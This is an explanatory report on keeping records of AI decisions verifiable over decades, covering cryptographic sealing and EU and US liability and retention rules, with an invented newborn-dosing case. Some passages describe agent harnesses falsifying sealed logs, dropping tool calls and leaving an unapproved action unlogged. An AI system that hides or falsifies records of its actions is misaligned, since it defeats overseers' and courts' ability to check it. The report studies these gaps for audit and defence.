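# How long records of AI decisions must remain trustworthy, and how to keep them so

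## What makes a record of an AI decision trustworthy

A record of an AI decision is any stored information about the system, its instructions, its actions or its outputs that somebody keeps so that other people can check it later. The decision might be to recommend a medicine, turn down a loan or send an email on someone's behalf. The log is the part of the record that the software writes automatically as events happen. Systems built on language models can also leave a transcript, which is the full text of a session, including the instructions, the inputs, any visible reasoning, calls to other software ("tool calls") and the outputs.

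People return to records of AI decisions mainly because someone was harmed and sues, because an accident or a breach of the rules is being investigated, or because researchers are checking an old system for misalignment that nobody noticed at the time. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not intend. Any of these can happen years after the decision, when the staff have moved on and the software that made it is several versions out of date.

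The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record. The evidence horizon is how long after a decision someone may still need a verifiable record of it. A hospital can keep a file for the full retention period and still end up with a record that nobody can show is genuine.

### The newborn case

The following case is invented. A manufacturer places dosing software for hospitals on the EU market on 1 September 2028. The software runs on a language model that another company hosts. On 1 March 2031 a hospital in the EU uses it for a two-day-old baby who, according to the chart, weighs 1.2 kg. The software reads the chart, calls a dose calculator and recommends 6 mg of a drug. A doctor accepts the recommendation, a pump delivers the dose, and nobody notices anything wrong that day.

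The legal duties depend partly on the date of sale. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, those duties start on 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, points out that the Act's requirements apply to these devices directly. That may change before 2031, because a pending proposal would make the EU's device rules the main framework instead, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The newborn case assumes that the law stays as it is and that the device counts as high-risk.

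### What a full record contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hospital scenario. A health system uses an assistant that drafts visit notes. Months after the launch, its safety office sees a cluster of delayed follow-ups. The office needs to know which version was running, which prompts and settings it used and how these changed, how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited, and who approved the wider rollout. According to the paper, in many current deployments these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

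For the newborn's dose, a full record would hold:

- the inputs and instructions: the chart data as the software read them, the manufacturer's standing instructions to the model, and any guideline the software looked up;
- the version of everything that shaped the answer, which means the model, the software around it, the dose calculator and the settings;
- the outputs, and every tool call with its exact arguments and result;
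- the human decisions: who accepted the dose, when, and what the screen showed them, but also who approved the software for use on newborns and on what conditions;
- the system's technical documentation.

The AI Act details the last item. Its list, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, includes the system's intended purpose, main design choices, training data and human oversight measures, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also includes changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime.

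*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes an eight-field format for recording single actions in finer detail. The format separates the action the model proposed from the command the software then ran, which a less detailed log would merge. It deliberately omits the model's reasoning, because that text varies between providers, raises privacy and property questions, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. This is sensible for a dispute over who deleted a database, but it is a loss for anyone looking for misalignment, who would want the reasoning and would also need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to run it again.

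*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. For example, a log that records every dose and every approval, but not the approval times, cannot show whether the doctor accepted the dose before the pump started.

The AI Act does little to close such gaps. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging over their lifetime, for broad purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after sale. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so manufacturers of dosing software can largely choose which fields to log.

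### Six properties a later reader needs

Suppose the hospital has filed all of this. A stranger who opens the file in 2045 needs it to have six properties, and it can lack any one of them while having the other five.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail alone in the newborn case |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The reader can get hold of the record. | A storage migration wipes the file. A dated fingerprint of it survives elsewhere. |
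| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since a stated time. | A database upgrade in 2036 rounds all stored weights, and 1.2 kg becomes 1 kg. |
| Authenticity | The record comes from the source it names. | The approval carries the doctor's name, but a colleague clicked "accept" on the doctor's unlocked computer. |
| Proof of time | The reader can establish when the record existed. | Everything is genuine, but the only date comes from the hospital's own clock, which its staff can set. |
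| Completeness | Nothing that should be in the record is missing. | The software first recommended 9 mg, the doctor refused, and only the second attempt reached the log. |
| Intelligibility | The reader can work out what the record means. | The entry reads "cfg 14, r3, 6.0" and nobody has the manufacturer's list of codes. |

The six properties in the table do not include truth. If a nurse typed 1.2 kg for a baby who weighed 1.0 kg, the record can have all six and still be wrong. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that runs a model, carries out its tool calls and records what happened. They gave the coding tool aider a cryptographic seal over its own log, then made it falsify that log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The seal passed verification in all 28 runs.

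### Hash, Merkle tree, signature and timestamp

Availability and intelligibility depend mostly on storage and maintenance. Mathematical tools help establish integrity, authenticity and proof of time. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any file into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file makes the result look completely different.

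A log from the newborn case has four records: (1) the chart gives 1.2 kg, (2) the software recommends 6 mg, (3) the doctor accepts, and (4) the pump delivers 6 mg. To keep the arithmetic short, their hashes here are the two-digit numbers 41, 07, 88 and 23. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The toy rule for combining two hashes is to triple the left one, add the right one and keep the last two digits. Records 1 and 2 give 3 × 41 + 7 = 130, so their combined hash is 30.

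Years later, someone changes record 2 from 6 mg to 4 mg, which makes the pump appear to be at fault. This changes the hash of record 2 to, say, 52.

| | Original log | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of record 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Hash of record 2 | 07 | **52** |
| Hash of record 3 | 88 | 88 |
| Hash of record 4 | 23 | 23 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 30 | **75** |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 87 | 87 |
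| Root | 77 | **12** |

The change runs up one branch and alters the root, so anyone who wrote down the original root, 77, can tell that the log has changed. With only two digits, about one alteration in a hundred would leave the root the same by chance. With SHA-256 at every step, nobody knows a practical way to alter the log without changing the root.

The tree also allows short proofs about single records. To prove that record 2 belongs to the log, the hospital gives an auditor that record and two numbers, 41 and 87. The auditor computes 07, then 30, then 77, without seeing the other three records. Each doubling of the log adds only one number to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach's result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB.

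Whoever controls the log can still alter record 2, recalculate the tree and present 12 as if it had always been the root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that logs kept inside the operator's own systems can give evidence of tampering, but the reader still has to trust the operator. An outside party therefore has to hold the original root, 77.

A digital signature shows where the root came from. The hospital computes the signature from 77 with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. The checker must get the public key by some route other than the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes checking software that rejects a key delivered with the signature, since a forger could attach his own. A signature does not stop the hospital itself from replacing 77 with 12, because the hospital still has the secret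 key and can sign either number.

A trusted timestamp shows the latest time at which a record could have been created. The hospital sends the hash, 77, to an outside timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement that this hash existed at 14:05 on 1 March 2031. The internet standard RFC 3161 defines the format. The authority never sees the baby's data, and a log with root 12 won't match the statement. The timestamp doesn't show when the pump ran or whether someone edited the log at 14:04.

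### What current designs prove

Very little of this is new. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta with linking hashes for timestamps, and Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates, with running Merkle logs at internet scale. Its own design protects the whole record of an AI agent's session with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle log. Other 2026 proposals combine much the same parts.

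To measure what each part contributes, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten places in an artificial log of 10,000 events. A plain log exposed none of the changes. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, exposed every swap but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry holds that entry's hash. Merkle trees over batches of 100 events exposed those changes too. A fork, where the operator keeps two versions of history and shows them to different people, was detectable only when the recorder had published its Merkle roots on a public blockchain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying a hash chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but that claim is too strong for the end of the chain.

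Where to publish the root depends partly on who has to trust whom. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain because the parties to a dispute need not have agreed on a trusted intermediary beforehand, and they put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks. They grant that a timestamp authority may be simpler and cheaper for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The newborn's parents would have made no such agreement, but a timestamp from an authority that neither side controls would still be far better evidence for them than the hospital's own word.

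Beshane acknowledges that the receipt his prototype signs for each decision does not prove that the model ran at all. If the calling software supplies a false model name or time, the system seals the false information. Ojewale and colleagues add that an audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another, a limit that matters in lawsuits.

### The problem of missing records

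A seal cannot protect an entry that nobody wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. By contrast, AILEX's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), a draft that was posted with the internet standards body IETF and expired in August 2026, includes a "Completeness Invariant", which it presents as a mathematical guarantee against selective logging. The invariant requires the number of logged attempts in each process to equal the total number of logged successes, refusals and errors. This exposes an attempt whose outcome has disappeared. But the guarantee is much weaker than its name suggests, because the totals still match if a recommendation left neither an attempt nor an outcome in the log.

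Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that better hashes or signatures would not reveal actions left out of a log. In one possible history at the newborn's hospital, the software recommends a single dose and the doctor approves it. In another, the software also sends a second dose to the pump without approval and leaves that dose out of the log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes and signatures. Any check that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both histories, so it can never soundly confirm that a doctor approved every dose. The proof assumes that the party under audit writes the log and can leave things out, which describes most AI logs.

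Zhao and colleagues give the teaching example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log for March is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its entry may have dropped out, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues judge that email "undecidable", along with another whose approval might have been in a server log that the firm lost in a storage migration. An auditor can refute the claim that a person approved every email with one well-documented exception, checked against a complete list of approvals, but to confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record from someone else that would have shown any exception.

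The same example raises the question of what counts as human approval. The agent's chat window shows a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has none. In the newborn's case, a click on "accept" in the dosing software is the software's own record of what the doctor did. A matching order in the hospital's prescribing system would be much better evidence of approval, though neither record shows what the doctor understood.

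In practice the second record is usually missing. Dai and colleagues had a language model audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, then had a model from another company judge them again. Neither model found a framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. The widely used coding harness SWE-agent, run exactly as released, saved records without some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected replies that contained several calls at once and recorded neither the replies nor its rejections, yet the files looked orderly. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, the model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean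 ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

Dai and colleagues placed a separate logger outside the harness, at the two points a harness cannot avoid: its traffic with the model, and the programs it starts and files it changes. They checked the harness's record and the logger's against each other, using rules fixed in advance, and detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to a hospital. The method also requires trusting whoever runs the second logger, unless another copy exists to check it against. In this test, the model provider had stored copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the logger's byte for byte.

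A hospital may already have other records to check the main one against. The pump and the prescribing system may each keep a log, and the company that hosts the model may hold copies of the calls to it. These records help only if somebody preserves them along with the main record, and if they all share an identifier that lets a reader match their entries.

### Keeping a record and being able to verify it

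An organisation can keep a record without being able to verify it. If the hospital stores the newborn's log as an ordinary file for thirty years and never sends a root outside, no one can prove that the file is genuine, even if it is. But a hash is not enough without the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the stored content disappears and no other copy exists, the published hash proves only that a log once existed. AILEX's draft provides for this with a final "hash-only" stage, in which the operator has permanently destroyed the content and keeps the fingerprints.

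If software reports a decision before the record reaches the disk, a crash in the milliseconds between can erase the record of something that has already happened. Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slows the system. It handled about 240 decisions a second instead of 27,000, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds instead of 0.14. That slowdown is serious for a busy chatbot but negligible for a neonatal ward.

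Files and their signatures age differently over decades. Files get lost and formats fall out of use, while signatures weaken, so someone has to add new proof over the old before it can be forged. AILEX's strictest level calls for keeping events for at least five years and timestamp records for at least ten, or longer if there is a lawsuit or investigation. A hospital that did the minimum could delete the newborn's log in March 2036, just after the child's fifth birthday, and would then keep the timestamp records for the deleted log for five more years.

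## How long after a decision a legal claim can arrive

A hospital that deletes the newborn's log in March 2036 takes the risk that someone will sue later. For legal claims, the evidence horizon is the sum of four periods: the time until harm appears, the time until someone traces it to the AI system, the time the law then allows for suing, and the length of the proceedings.

Suppose the dose damaged the child's hearing. The parents notice in March 2035, and in March 2037 a specialist connects the damage to the dosing software. Under EU law, they would then have three years, until March 2040, to sue. If they sue then and the case lasts five years, the court may still need the log in March 2045, fourteen years after the dose.

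An expiry period caps part of that sum. It is an outer limit after which a claim ends whether or not the victim knew of the harm, and for this software it normally falls on 1 September 2038. The family would therefore have eighteen months to sue after the specialist's finding, and not three years. As a formula, where "min" means whichever is shorter:

evidence horizon = min(harm + tracing + time to sue, time from decision to expiry) + proceedings

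The cap does not cover court proceedings, because a claim filed on the last day continues until the courts finish with it. If the case takes five years, somebody must be able to verify the newborn's log until September 2043.

### The EU's time limits

These limits come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which member states must turn into national law. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business.

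The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person can't claim under the directive, because the European Union decided that purely economic loss and discrimination should not by themselves trigger this liability. They would have to claim under a different law, with different deadlines.

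For the harms it covers, the directive gives the injured person three years to sue, starting when they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, whatever the person knew, unless they have already sued. That limit becomes twenty-five years if the person could not sue within ten years because of "the latency of a personal injury".

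The twenty-five-year limit is new, and it is narrower than it looks. The European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe it as a rule for injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge according to medical evidence. Suppose the newborn's hearing loss was obvious in 2032 but nobody suspected the software until 2040. The symptoms were not slow to emerge, so on a plain reading the longer limit does not apply and the claim expired in 2038. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a bad recommendation that a doctor accepted looks from outside like the doctor's own decision, and tracing the harm to the software may take longer than the harm takes to show.

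The directive preserves national rules that suspend the three-year period. French law, for example, generally stops limitation periods from running against minors, so a child's three years may start only at eighteen. But the article setting the ten- and twenty-five-year limits has no such clause, so by then the child's claim would usually have expired.

### Why the clock starts with the sale

The expiry period starts when the manufacturer places the product on the market, not when the software makes the harmful decision. The European Union reasons that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable indefinitely. The directive also holds them liable for a defective product rather than for each thing the product does.

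A dose that the software recommended in September 2028 therefore stays open to an ordinary claim for almost ten years, but one from August 2038 stays open for a month at most. If the hospital kept every log for five years, it would delete the 2028 log five years before ordinary claims expire and keep the 2038 log for almost five years after they have. Keeping logs for a fixed number of years after each decision is the wrong rule for this purpose. The hospital needs the product's market date and should keep it with the log.

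That date can be hard to determine for software. The directive defines placing on the market as the first time anyone makes a product available in the EU. For physical goods, EU guidance applies this to each unit, not to the product line. It is less clear which date counts when a hospital subscribes to a cloud service two years after its launch. The newborn case assumes that 1 September 2028 is the right date for the hospital involved.

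A substantial modification restarts the expiry period. If the manufacturer replaced the underlying language model on 1 June 2030 and the change was substantial, the ordinary expiry date would move to 1 June 2040 and the one for latent injuries to 1 June 2055. In the European Union, software updates and an AI system's continuous learning can count as substantial modifications, but minor updates do not change the expiry date.

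Product safety rules define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, the directive treats a change as substantial if it meets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk. A manufacturer that described future model swaps in its risk assessment could therefore argue under this test that the period for bringing a claim never restarted. The family would argue the opposite, and both sides would need the version history and the 2028 risk assessment to show which deadline applies.

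### How far member states have got

The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the previous directive, from 1985, unless someone substantially modifies them later. The original text of the new rules had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026, but some guides, including one from the law blog Product Law Perspective, still use the old date.

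Many countries will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that as of late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, seven had started work but not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since passed its law. Parliament approved it on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by the Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026). Austria closed a consultation on its draft on 12 November but had no government bill by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks late, according to the parliament's report *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges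 riksdag, 2026).

An EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its residents mostly depend on the old law until it does so, and the courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. This is a problem for someone hurt in 2027, but it should be resolved by the time of the newborn's dose in 2031.

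### Claims based on fault

The directive does not affect national claims on other grounds, including negligence. The family would need such a claim to sue the doctor or the hospital, because neither made the software. They could also bring one against the manufacturer after the product claim has expired.

These claims can last much longer. In Germany, the ordinary limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the victim learned of the claim or failed to learn of it through gross negligence. For injuries to life, body or health, the German Civil Code adds an outer limit of thirty years from the act that caused the damage. If the newborn's hospital is in Germany, the thirty-year limit for a claim against it starts with the decision.

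| Event | Date | Time after the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expiry of the product claim | 1 September 2038 | 7.5 years |
| The child turns eighteen | 27 February 2049 | 18 years |
| Expiry of the product claim for a latent injury | 1 September 2053 | 22.5 years |
| German outer limit for a fault claim | 1 March 2061 | 30 years |

The ordinary product claim expires when the child is seven, so only the parents or another representative can bring it. On 1 March 2049, eighteen years after the dose, the child has been an adult for two days and has four and a half years left to sue, but only for an injury that was slow to emerge. If the child sued on the last possible day in 2053 and the case took five years, the court would need the log more than 27 years after the dose. For the German fault claim, the same calculation gives 35 years.

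Fault claims are harder to prove, and the directive's help with evidence does not cover them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in fault cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient. The Commission has defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). For now, families with fault claims depend on national procedure.

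### Time limits in the United States

American deadlines differ by state and by type of claim, but most combine a few common rules. One is the discovery rule, which delays the start of the limitation period until the victim discovers the injury, or should have discovered it. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran lost hearing after a government hospital treated his infected leg with an antibiotic in 1968. In January 1969 he learned that the drug was probably responsible. In 1971 another doctor told him that the hospital should not have used it, and he sued in 1972. The Supreme Court held that he was too late because the two-year limitation period had started in 1969, when he knew of the injury and its cause.

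The EU's rule is more favorable to claimants on this point, because its three years start only when the victim knows or should know of the defect as well as the harm. A family who knew in 2032 that a dose had harmed their child, but had no reason to suspect faulty software, would still have three full years from when they learned of the defect, unless their right to claim expired first.

Many states also suspend the limitation period for minors. In New York, a child with a product liability claim generally has until three years after turning eighteen to sue. For medical malpractice, however, the state doesn't extend a child's deadline beyond ten years after the claim arose. If the newborn's hospital were in New York, the family would normally have until March 2041 to sue the doctor for malpractice, while the child could sue the manufacturer until February 2052. The same log would therefore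 be relevant to two claims with deadlines about eleven years apart.

Statutes of repose are the American version of expiry periods. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), an electronics company sold a former plant site in North Carolina in 1987. In 2009, people who owned land on and near the site learned that their well water was contaminated, and later sued. State law ended such claims ten years after the defendant's last act, so their claims had expired twelve years before they learned of the contamination. A federal law delays the start of limitation periods for this kind of pollution, but the Supreme Court held that it does not delay statutes of repose.

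### Who loses when the record is gone

Under the directive, a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. A manufacturer that hands over "cfg 14, r3, 6.0" may have to explain the codes, even if that means compiling a new document.

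If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The claimant still has to prove the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes the link if the damage is typical of the defect.

The law is less clear about evidence that no longer exists. The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A manufacturer that deleted the newborn's log in 2036, on schedule and before anyone complained, can argue in 2038 that it has nothing to disclose and so has not breached the duty. The presumption clearly applies to a company that hides a log, but a court would have to stretch the text to apply it to routine deletion. The European Union left sanctions for breaching the duty to national law, so the outcome may differ between countries.

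The court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered. The European Union gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. That example covers software that could not keep a log, but does not clearly cover software whose log somebody later deleted.

The other route matters more for AI. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, for instance because the technology is complex, the court must presume whichever the claimant has shown to be likely. The European Union names machine learning as one source of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. A missing log would add to the family's difficulties and so strengthen their case for the presumption, but it could also leave them with too little evidence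 to show that a defect was likely. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, so the threshold may be lower there (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026).

The duty to disclose also binds only the parties to the case. If the family sues only the manufacturer, the hospital and the company that hosts the language model are third parties, and whether they must hand anything over depends on national law. These third parties may hold the log and the copies of the model calls.

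In American federal courts, the consequences of losing a record depend on why it was lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once it should expect a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and nobody can restore or replace the lost information, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or deciding the case against that party.

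Google faced this rule when the game company Epic sued it over Google's app store. Google's staff had used chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours, and Google let this continue during the case. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. An AI developer that automatically deletes transcripts after thirty days faces the same risk if it keeps doing so after a complaint arrives. But the hospital normally doesn't break this rule if it deletes its logs on a regular schedule years before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit.

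### Whether records only help claimants

A company's lawyer might conclude that the company is safest if it lawfully deleted the log long before any claim. The log could prove the defect, and without it the family may never make its claim plausible enough to trigger disclosure. This reasoning has some merit for a manufacturer with a bad product, no complaints so far and no legal duty to keep the log, and nothing in the directive's text clearly refutes it.

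But the manufacturer doesn't control the other records. The hospital has the chart, the pump may have its own log, and the family has the child's medical history. If these survive and implicate the software, the family may have enough for a presumption, and the manufacturer would need its own records to rebut it. A log might show that the software received a weight of 2.1 kg because someone mistyped 1.2, or that it recommended 0.6 mg and the pump delivered 6 mg. Such a log could defeat the claim, provided the manufacturer can prove that nobody has edited it since 2031.

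The directive also puts the burden of proving most defences on the defendant. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Manufacturers keep this defence for software under their control, except where national law excludes it, as Finland's does. Product Law Perspective writes that they lose it, but this misreads the exception for such software, which removes only the separate defence that the defect arose after the sale. To use the scientific defence in 2038, a manufacturer would need test reports and risk assessments from as far back as 2028.

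Records also help determine who ultimately pays. If the hosted model was a defective component, the manufacturer and the model company can each be liable to the child for the whole amount. Whichever of them pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. A mistake by the doctor would not reduce what a manufacturer of defective software owes the child, but it may affect the manufacturer's claim against the hospital for a contribution. These disputes can start after the child's case has ended, so a defendant may need the log for longer than the family does.

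## How long current rules require AI records to be kept

The law sets the period for suing and the period for keeping records separately, and for AI the two differ greatly. In the newborn case, an ordinary product claim expires in September 2038, but the EU AI Act's firm minimum period for keeping the dose log ends in September 2031. The United States has no general retention period for AI logs, only rules for particular agencies, employers and industries.

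### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

EU law requires automatic logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, puts this duty on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the newborn case, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

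The Act does not explain how to work out the appropriate period, and the only definite number it gives is six months. A regulator could argue that software meant for newborns needs a longer period because harm to a newborn may take years to appear. A manufacturer could reply that six months is enough because doctors notice most dosing errors within days, but the regulator's argument would be stronger. Article 19 also doesn't specify when the period starts. The natural reading is that it starts when the system writes the log.

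Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events throughout its lifetime. This is a design requirement, so it does not lengthen this retention period. The dosing software must still be able to write logs in its tenth year, but Article 12 does not require anyone to keep the logs from its first year.

Providers must keep documentation for ten years from the day the system goes on the market or into service. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, a copy of the legal text, lists what they must hold ready for the authorities: the technical documentation, the documents on quality management, any changes and decisions by the bodies that certify products, and the declaration that the system meets EU rules. Member states must also arrange for these documents to stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

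Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as the dosing software. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the stated reason was that technical standards and certifying bodies were not ready. The guide lists eleven changes to the Act, and none alters the six-month or ten-year period.

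Neither duty applies to some older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the start date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The dosing software went on the market thirty days after the rules for medical devices began. If the manufacturer had launched it in July 2028, sold it only to private hospitals and never substantially changed it, the Act would not have required anyone to keep the newborn's log.

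### Records that neither period covers

Both log duties apply only to logs the organisation controls. If the dosing software writes its log to the hospital's server, the hospital must keep it and the manufacturer may not have to. The company that hosts the language model may hold the full text of the model calls, but neither duty applies to it because it neither sells the dosing software nor uses it on patients. The manufacturer would need a contract that gives it a copy of that text or requires the host to keep one.

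The documentation describes the product rather than individual doses, and it doesn't have to include the model's weights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to keep their model documentation for ten years after release, but this too is only a description of the model. If the host deletes the model in 2033, everyone involved could have all the required documents and still be unable to run it again.

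The ten years can also end while people are still using the software. For a dose in August 2038, the hospital would have to keep the log until February 2039, but under the AI Act the manufacturer could discard the documentation in September 2038. Anyone reading the log after that might have no list of codes to explain it. The EU's medical device rules largely prevent this for the dosing software, because their ten years start when the last device covered by the manufacturer's declaration goes on the market. Hiring software has no similar rule to extend the period.

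Most AI systems are not high-risk under the Act. For example, neither duty usually applies to a coding agent, even if it deletes a company's database.

Neither duty requires anyone to prove that the logs haven't been altered. Article 15 obliges providers to protect high-risk systems against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the Act doesn't require hashes, signatures or outside timestamps for stored logs. A hospital that kept the newborn's log in an ordinary, editable file for six months would probably comply.

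### When a US agency's prompts are federal records

American rules on AI records are most detailed for the federal government, where AI tools had over 3.4 million users in May 2026 (Will, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, 2026). An agency may destroy a federal record only if a schedule approved by the National Archives allows it, whereas a private company can normally delete anything that no rule requires it to keep. The restriction on agencies covers only material that counts as a federal record.

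Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system. Using an AI tool does not by itself create a record. A prompt that an official saves and sends to colleagues is likely to be a record, and so is an AI summary that serves as the official minutes of a meeting. Research results that nobody uses are probably not records. A model that an agency builds for itself is a record, but an unmodified commercial product such as ChatGPT is not. If the only copy of a conversation is on the AI company's servers, the agency has not necessarily "received" it in the legal sense.

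Agencies can destroy some prompts soon after use, even if the prompts count as records. The National Archives lets agencies destroy a "transitory" record, which they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they no longer need it. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, which staff use to create a later record, once the later record exists. If an official asks a model to draft a letter refusing someone a benefit, the agency keeps the letter for as long as it keeps other such letters. But it could probably destroy the prompt straight away, even though the prompt might be the only evidence that the official had told the model to find a reason to refuse.

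Training data is subject to a stricter rule because the general schedules don't yet cover data that an agency manages solely to train AI. If such data are federal records, the agency must keep them until the National Archives approves a schedule for them.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* on the legal site Just Security, object that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their AI interactions. One of the guidance's examples supports their objection. In it, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. Keeping the trail does not make it a federal record, but any part that the security department captures to investigate an employee becomes one. If the agency deletes the trail before anyone becomes suspicious, investigators have nothing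 to capture.

The guidance partly addresses this objection, because material can be a federal record even if no existing retention policy covers it, and an agency's reliance on it in a decision weighs heavily towards treating it as one. But each agency decides for itself what it relied on, and outsiders can hardly challenge that judgement once the prompts are gone.

In 2025, reporters in Washington State used state public records law to obtain city employees' ChatGPT conversations, according to Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026). They found that ChatGPT had written, word for word, half of a funding request from the mayor of Bellingham, and they also reported alleged bid-rigging. The finished documents alone might not have revealed either. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg, whose article Reason excerpts, wrote that no court had yet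 published a decision on whether public records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots. He expects poor record retention to be one practical barrier to access.

### The Justice Department's "reliable account"

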